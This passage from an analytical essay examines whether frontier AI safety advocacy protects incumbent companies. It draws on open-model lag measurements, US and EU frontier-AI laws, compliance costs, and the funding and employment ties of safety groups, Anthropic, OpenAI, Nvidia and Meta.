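Anthropic is the hardest to classify. It supported disclosure when other companies wouldn't, and it let in outside evaluators before any law required it. Neither did much to hinder competitors. The controls it requested on chips and distillation would hinder them a great deal, and those requests are the best evidence that Anthropic wants rules that protect its lead. The October draft fits the opposite kind of capture, in which a company accepts a law but makes sure the government can rarely use it. Sacks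 accuses Anthropic of running a single strategy of regulatory capture, but that doesn't explain why it would draft a bill that also protected its competitors from the government. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic wants more regulation than the other companies do, but becomes more cautious when a particular rule could stop it from selling its models.

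## Evidence on whether rivals were kept out

A company can want to shut out competitors and fail, so its motives and its lobbying don't settle whether any rival was kept out.

### The Google memo

In early April 2023 a senior Google engineer, Luke Sernau, circulated an internal document titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI", according to Fortune. It leaked a month later, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published the text (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*). Sernau wrote it just after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Hobbyists were adapting the model with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. This cost about $100 for the popular model sizes. Sernau thought they were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion weights that Google struggled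 to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

From this he predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that giant models would slow their makers down because people can improve small ones faster. He expected open models to eventually overtake OpenAI unless it changed its policy. He also expected secrecy to fail in any case, since researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and took what they knew with them. He named Meta as the one clear winner.

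Sernau overestimated the open models when he wrote that the best were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, later ran models from that period through four standard tests. Llama 2, which Meta released that summer, scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. No open model closed that gap until July 2024, and the one that did had 405 billion weights. The strongest open models since then have also been very large.

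He has also been wrong about customers so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since it put its coding tool on general sale in May 2025. Meta didn't stay the champion of open models either. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through the company's own interface.

But Sernau was right about secrecy. Cloutier and colleagues, whose firm published his memo but disagreed with it at the time, now write that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long a secret lasts.

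### DeepSeek and Kimi

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of whether secrecy keeps rivals out, because OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the lag at 130 days. DeepSeek also published its method, and in April 2025 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cited DeepSeek's paper as the most detailed technical explanation of the approach.

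One analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But R1's good test scores didn't immediately take business from OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues say that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast it with the open models of 2026, which they think can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

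The best known of these is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and lost to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than other frontier models at hacking, according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026).

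Secrecy did not keep Moonshot out, but people disagree about how the company caught up. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using chips it was not allowed to have and of training on the outputs of American models. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. If the official was right, withholding weights protects a company less than it seems to, because a rival can become a customer and train on the outputs. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. If she was right, Moonshot worked out most of what it needed for itself.

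### How large the gap is

Raschka measures how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so he puts the gap at about three months. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew because a month passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

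Epoch AI's general measure averages out these jumps. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Open models lagged by four months on average. This method is lenient toward open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it has at least a 5% chance of being as good. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

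In cybersecurity the gap is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry co-wrote for Epoch AI in October, applies the same kind of index to hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, so the difference between Raschka's three months and these 6-7 months doesn't show that open models are especially bad at hacking.

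The UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated company networks to attack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months before it on the tasks and almost seven months before it on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

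All these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can train a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The closed companies also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

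Whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking depends on how it is measured. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a leap by a closed laboratory. They find that open developers caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before, taking five to six months in the latest. But this trend has only three points, and the researchers chose where the eras begin. Epoch AI found that the average lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than in the years before.

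### What the lead was worth

Even a lead of a few months can be worth a great deal if customers want the best model available and the leader keeps releasing new ones. For this reason, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Its author still pays for the most capable closed model, and so do Cloutier and colleagues, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their own tests. They say Anthropic has built better products around its model, an advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy about how it trained the model.

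Competition from open models seems to limit what the companies can charge. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek, though the cheaper models didn't always get as far. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, it charged half Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

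Open models have also won many users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a developer picks, had open weights. The ranking counts tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. This result probably overstates open models' share of the whole market, because Mozilla campaigns for open source and OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models. Mozilla's survey found that developers were less likely to get open models into finished products, mainly because the tools for running them were poor.

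Companies that sell closed models can also lose most of the usage to open models and still earn most of the revenue. Suppose open models handled twice as many tokens as closed ones but sold them at a tenth of the price. The sellers of open models would then earn $20 for every $100 that the closed companies earned, or a sixth of the total.

### Secrecy and computing power

It is hard to say how much of the closed companies' lead comes from secrecy, because they also have more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. It would have had the same problem even if OpenAI and Anthropic had published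 everything they knew.

Epoch AI's estimates of how much arithmetic went into training each model help to separate the effect of know-how from that of computing power. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. If OpenAI's secrets had been both essential and well kept, a company using so much less computing power should not have come that close. More computing power did not guarantee a lead either, since Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, and scored 147. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the differences between the three scores are within the margin of error. Still, the comparison suggests that know-how matters and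 that a determined rival can acquire it within months.

Secrecy about methods seems to have delayed the leading companies' rivals briefly. Withholding the weights is probably worth much more to the leading companies, because any company with enough chips could sell access to a published model for little more than it costs to run. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, it would keep its technical lead but lose most of its profit on that model.

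A company without enough chips can gain more by releasing a model's weights than by keeping the model closed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that by releasing K3's weights, Moonshot could "unlock" computers that other firms had paid for while still selling its own subscriptions. Keeping a model closed is therefore most valuable to companies that already have the hardware to serve it, usually the incumbents.

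In 2023, the critics Ng and Howard worried about start-ups and volunteers, but the companies that caught up were not quite the ones they had in mind. Seven of the eight open models in Mozilla's ranking came from China, and most start-ups anywhere are unable to train a leading model. Small firms benefit because they can build on these models cheaply, but they have not reached the frontier themselves. The cost of chips is enough to explain that, even without secrecy.

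### What the laws require

The other half of the charge concerns regulation. These are the main rules that Western governments have adopted for frontier models since 2023. Thresholds given in operations count the calculations used to train a model.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Same duties; ordered a study of open weights |
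| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Same duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Same duties |
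| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Same duties |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose model rules since August 2025) | All general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the threshold, risk assessment, incident reports and security | Exempt from most documentation below the threshold; no exemption above it |

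None of these laws requires a licence to build a model or forbids publishing weights. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, wording that leaves them free to release the weights later.

The executive order burdened hardly anyone before it was repealed. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5, which came out after the repeal, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The best-performing open models at the start of 2026 took far fewer. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's own open model below the European threshold of 10²⁵ as well. Larger models such as Kimi K3 may well be above it.

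*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that, because training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold that covers only the leading companies today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This warning applies best to the European law, which, unlike California's and New York's, sets no minimum revenue.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of the AI Act's cost depend a good deal on who makes them. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization takes money from technology companies, predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It relied partly on a study for the European Commission, which had proposed the law and had an interest in making it look affordable. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies who had worked on that study objected that the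 prediction misused their figures. They said their estimate of a 17% overhead applied only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements.

That dispute was about high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, not about frontier models. The European Union has since postponed the duties for those uses to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026, so nobody can yet say whose estimate was closer.

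The American state laws require much less. A company that already writes a safety framework has to publish it and follow it. In New York, the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The Illinois audits will probably cost companies the most. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as the first that any state has required. Even if audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, they would not drive out a mid-sized rival.

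### The forecast of 2023

Fear of extinction has not led to laws that cripple open-source AI, though critics warned in 2023 that it would. Open models are better and more widely used than they were then, and American companies are releasing more of them. Krywko notes that the start-up Thinking Machines Lab published its first open model in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google offer open models alongside their closed ones. Amazon followed in December.

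The critics can answer that they helped prevent rivals from being kept out. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of very expensive models take reasonable care that their models, including versions cheaply modified by others, did not cause a catastrophe. Meta could not have controlled such versions of its models. In Europe, France and Germany had resisted strict duties for general-purpose models. If opponents helped to stop or soften these measures, the forecast that rivals would be kept out failed partly because people believed it and acted on it.

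This defence is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the opposition. It does explain why SB 53 was so much milder than SB 1047. But it can't support the claim that safety rules actually protect the incumbents, because the rules that might have done so never took effect. It also counts against the idea that the incumbents could get whatever rules they wanted, since OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency and there still isn't one three and a half years later.

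The strongest government action against a model in 2026 restricted an incumbent and helped its competitors with open models. When the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models on safety grounds in June, Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some foreign customers.

### What could still change

The forecast came closest to being right in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared. Officials considered keeping Chinese models out of the American market. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that this "could lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". According to Just Security, the ideas included emergency powers over transactions with Chinese developers, a ban on their models in government systems, and informal pressure on companies that used them. Mozilla says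 Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Soon afterwards, the White House issued a voluntary framework for AI developers that did not cover open models (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

A ban would have had most of the effect critics feared, because the best open models are Chinese and the American ones are about three months further behind. But the officials' main arguments were about China and had little to do with human extinction. Someone who predicted in 2023 that talk of extinction would lead to such a ban would therefore have been mostly wrong about the cause, even though the result matched the prediction.

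The compulsory tests that Amodei has asked for could also delay or prevent the release of some open models. Some evidence suggests that open developers could tolerate a delay. In August, the open-weight company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). The delay went against Z.ai's commercial interest, and the company justified it with the same safety argument that closed companies use.

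Despite the delay, the model could still do harm. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for Firefox before users had received them and build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. AISI regards the months between closed and open models as time for defenders to repair their systems before everyone has the same tools. The incumbents also earn their highest profits in those months. A rule that lengthened the gap would give defenders more time for repairs and incumbents more time at peak profits, and governments will find such a rule more tempting as open models become better at hacking.

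## Evidence on who funds and employs each side

Critics of the leading AI companies often cite the safety advocates' funding, and the advocates often cite the critics' employers. Both are mostly right about the facts. But a financial tie only shows that someone could gain from holding a view, and people often take money and jobs from organizations they already agree with. What people say when it might hurt their funder or employer is better evidence, and fairness requires asking both sides for it.

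### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Many of the ties on the safety side are through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the research it funded.

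Open Philanthropy also disclosed some personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised the organization and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

According to the announcement, OpenAI emphasized distributing AI widely when it launched, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The grant can't have caused the change, since Sutskever had already argued for less openness in January 2016. But it did give a board seat to someone from an organization that took the case for secrecy seriously, two years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Open Philanthropy had no AI product to protect, so its concern is more likely to have been sincere.

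The size of the grant drew criticism at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was getting an endorsement as much as money. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which worked only on the dangers of AI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

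Karnofsky, who had helped to fund OpenAI, left its board in 2021, after the Amodeis and other employees had left to found Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and through her has a financial interest in both companies. In January 2025 he took a job at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models.

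Karnofsky did not always support what was good for OpenAI's business. The Verge's list of exhibits from Musk v. Altman includes a 2017 email to Musk from his aide Shivon Zilis, who reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. This is hearsay, but it suggests that Karnofsky was prepared to use Open Philanthropy's money against OpenAI's commercial plans.

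Two of the best-known donors to AI safety also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz later promised that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That is a real sacrifice, given how much the shares have since risen. But the non-profit still has more to spend if Anthropic does well, so people who hope for its grants may have an interest in the company's success even though Moskovitz doesn't.

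### The policy network in Washington

Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), described how Open Philanthropy had become a major source of money for AI policy work. The grants below come mostly from that article:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Later withheld its models and methods |
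| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | Now wants frontier development to stop |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | By 2019, and 2021 | $97 million | Its experts testified to Congress about existential risk |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | Organized the extinction statement |
| Horizon Institute | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Paid AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies |
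| RAND Corporation | 2023 | $15.5 million | Its chief executive recommended licensing |

Fellows funded through Horizon worked for three senators leading the work on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system. Horizon said that it had no policy agenda and didn't choose fellows for their views on existential risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in an earlier document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing a diversity of views.

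Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. One can accept this without suspecting the fellows of wrongdoing, because legislators who rely on a fellow for technical advice ought to know who pays the fellow, even when the advice is good.

The licensing proposals fit the critics' account better than anything else in the article. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't finished. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing, and that September he joined the trust Anthropic had set up to help govern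 the company. RAND said that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic and that funders could not influence RAND's conclusions.

But Anthropic doesn't seem to have wanted a licensing system. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed one because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was working for Anthropic, it was asking for a rule he had publicly rejected. Altman did want licences, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI money but held no shares in it. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy also argued that the rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups, but whether they would depends on where legislators set the threshold.

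Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent scientist on the safety side, has some of the same funders. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, and its early backers included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. He had been warning about existential risk for two years by then, so their funding can't explain why he started.

### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

The largest sums have yet to arrive. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge was worth $112 billion when the company's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, but many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

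If 5% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $5.6 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Nobody has received the pledged money yet, so it can't explain what safety groups said in 2023, but groups that hope to receive some of it may already be considering how the donors would react to a critical report.

Karnofsky himself has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the organizations that might review its safety claims. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* asked some of these organizations what they would accept. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with on major decisions about risk, and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI does take money from large AI companies,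 and it is the source of much of the evidence about how far open models lag and of the review that found Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to be real. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of its journalism.

Donors can have an influence without telling anyone what to write, because they choose groups whose views they share, and those groups then hire more people and publish more reports. Anthropic's employees may naturally prefer to fund research that makes models safer rather than campaigns to close their employer down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving might instead have thought the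 campaign would fail. Either way, moderate groups get more money than radical ones, and a legislator who hears mostly from moderate groups may think that nearly everyone worried about AI wants what Anthropic wants.

### When advocates turn on the companies

Some people with these ties have taken positions that would be disastrous for the companies. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. If governments agreed, Anthropic's shares would lose most of their value, and so would the charitable pledges that depend on them. Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause at that level would have suited OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, much better than Anthropic,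 which was trying to catch up.

The campaign group PauseAI has protested outside the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Protesters also fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office.

In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had questioned its conduct, most of them over its plan to become a more conventional company. A sheriff's deputy brought one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, during dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages about OpenAI with California legislators and the company's former employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode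 had taken Musk's side in court and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode.

Kwon asked a fair question aggressively. Musk owns a competitor and had given money to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But OpenAI, an incumbent, was now accusing safety campaigners of serving a rival, and it is unlikely to have done so if they had been working for OpenAI.

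The subpoenas are weaker evidence about Anthropic, the company with which the safety movement now has most of its ties. The better evidence is that people close to the movement have attacked Anthropic too. METR said that Anthropic's risk reports didn't support some of their own conclusions. Calvin and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, were among the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft bill, even though an early investor in Anthropic provided the money to create Transformer's main funder.

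Some people who worry about catastrophe also think policy work at any AI company is just corporate lobbying. They argue that frontier models cost so much that only a company that maximizes profit can attract the investors and computing power to build them. Such a company, they say, won't keep paying staff to write proposals that would hurt its products, however sincere the staff are. They still value technical safety research at the companies, because customers want safe products too, but they think legislators should trust an AI company on policy no more than any other business. This is close to what LeCun says about Anthropic, although these critics fear the technology.

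### Jacob Coxon

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted a lot of attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the early and most expensive stage of training models. He thought Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to say this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at the company for four months, and the shares would have vested after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and he had written in his post that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". He kept his shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to Anthropic's reputation. But he had criticized OpenAI at least as severely and wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would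 probably have made those shares less valuable.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A company preparing to sell shares would not normally want its staff to say such things, so the two researchers probably meant them.

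The companies' response to Coxon's post fits LeCun's view that sincere warnings can help incumbents. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, and published his own plan for pacing the frontier. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies had treated the post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders shortly before they went public. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported.

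### The petition

Signing "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition for government tools to slow AI down, took much less courage. It had 1,224 signatories the day after publication, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories worked for competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

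The signatories' employers were unlikely to punish them for signing the petition. OpenAI, which had helped to shape it, endorsed it, and so did Anthropic. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Many signatories also owned shares in companies that might keep their lead if everyone slowed down together.

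The petition also deliberately avoided asking any company to stop on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no single laboratory was in a position to do so. They may be right, but their employers could therefore support the petition without giving anything up until governments acted.

Still, it would be hard to get more than a thousand people at rival companies to fake the same fear, so the petition is good evidence that the worry is common among those who build the models. It doesn't show that most of them share it, since Anthropic alone had about four times as many employees as there were signatories. The signature of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, looks the least self-interested, because Meta was trying to catch up and had the most to lose from a slowdown that kept every company in its current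 position.

### Who profits from open models

Companies can make money by giving models away, or by encouraging others to. Suppose 100 businesses each pay $100 a month for an AI service, of which $70 goes to the company that developed the model and $30 pays for chips. Then someone publishes an equally good model for free. The price falls to $40, of which the developer gets $10, so 200 businesses now buy the service. The developer's monthly income drops from $7,000 to $2,000, while spending on chips doubles from $3,000 to $6,000.

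Nvidia sells chips, so Jensen Huang has a commercial reason to defend open weights whatever he thinks about safety. Open models give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Google runs its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. If a few such companies controlled all the best models, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or do without it. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Huang risks harming Nvidia's investment when he accuses Anthropic's leaders of ulterior motives, though he probably cares more about selling chips.

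*How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) treats Anthropic's refusal to sign Nvidia's letter as a sign of selfish motives, since hundreds of other companies did sign. But many of those companies had an interest too. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Perplexity and Replit build products on models they would like to get more cheaply. Even a large number of signatures from companies that want lower prices is weak evidence about whether the cheaper models are safe.

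Venture investors gain in a similar way. They own shares in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and some own shares in companies that release models. For example, Marc Andreessen's firm led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023, six months after he published his essay on bootleggers and Baptists.

They have also spent more on politics than Anthropic has. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who support safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend that year. The fund's main backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman's support suggests that not all of OpenAI's leaders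 are counting on regulation to protect the company.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is a more complicated case because his firm has invested in Anthropic, and he was proud of the investment. Still, in September 2026 he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for "very dangerous" and said he didn't want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he particularly objected to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules.

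If Lonsdale is right that such rules entrench Anthropic, he was arguing against his own interest as a shareholder, which makes him more believable than Huang. But he also invests in many smaller technology companies, and he was an early supporter of Leading the Future, so he doesn't object to rich people funding campaigns about AI. And if the rules would hurt Anthropic, he was protecting his investment by attacking them. One can't use his stake to judge his argument without first deciding whether it is correct.

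### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta is the best test of whether a defender of open models will stay one when its interests change. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which made the familiar arguments that openness improves safety and spreads power. He was also frank about what Meta would gain. Apple's control over what apps could do on its phones had hurt Meta, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor that way again. Other developers would improve Meta's Llama models and build tools for them. Meta could afford to give the models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". It makes its money from advertising, so free models took income from OpenAI and Google without reducing Meta's own sales.

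A year later he was more cautious, writing in his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was consistent with his 2024 statement that Meta would not release a model if doing so became irresponsible. But the warning came as Meta was spending enormous sums to hire researchers from its competitors and build a new laboratory. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

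Zuckerberg was making the same safety argument that LeCun, when he was Meta's chief scientist, had accused other companies of using to get open models banned. He may have been sincere. A model close to superintelligence would be more dangerous to release than Llama was, and Meta's giving these reasons for caution doesn't make them false. But Meta had also started investing so much in AI that giving the results away would be much more expensive. OpenAI made a similar change between 2016 and GPT-4, and there too, both safety and profit favored the change.

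If danger was Meta's main reason for withholding models, it should have kept publishing those no more capable than what anyone could already download, since withholding them would protect nobody. A company that had come to see its models as valuable would withhold even the harmless ones. Meta still signed Nvidia's letter in July 2026, three months after it released Muse Spark. It could keep its best model closed and benefit from other companies' open models, so it gave up little by supporting openness.

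### Critics with less at stake

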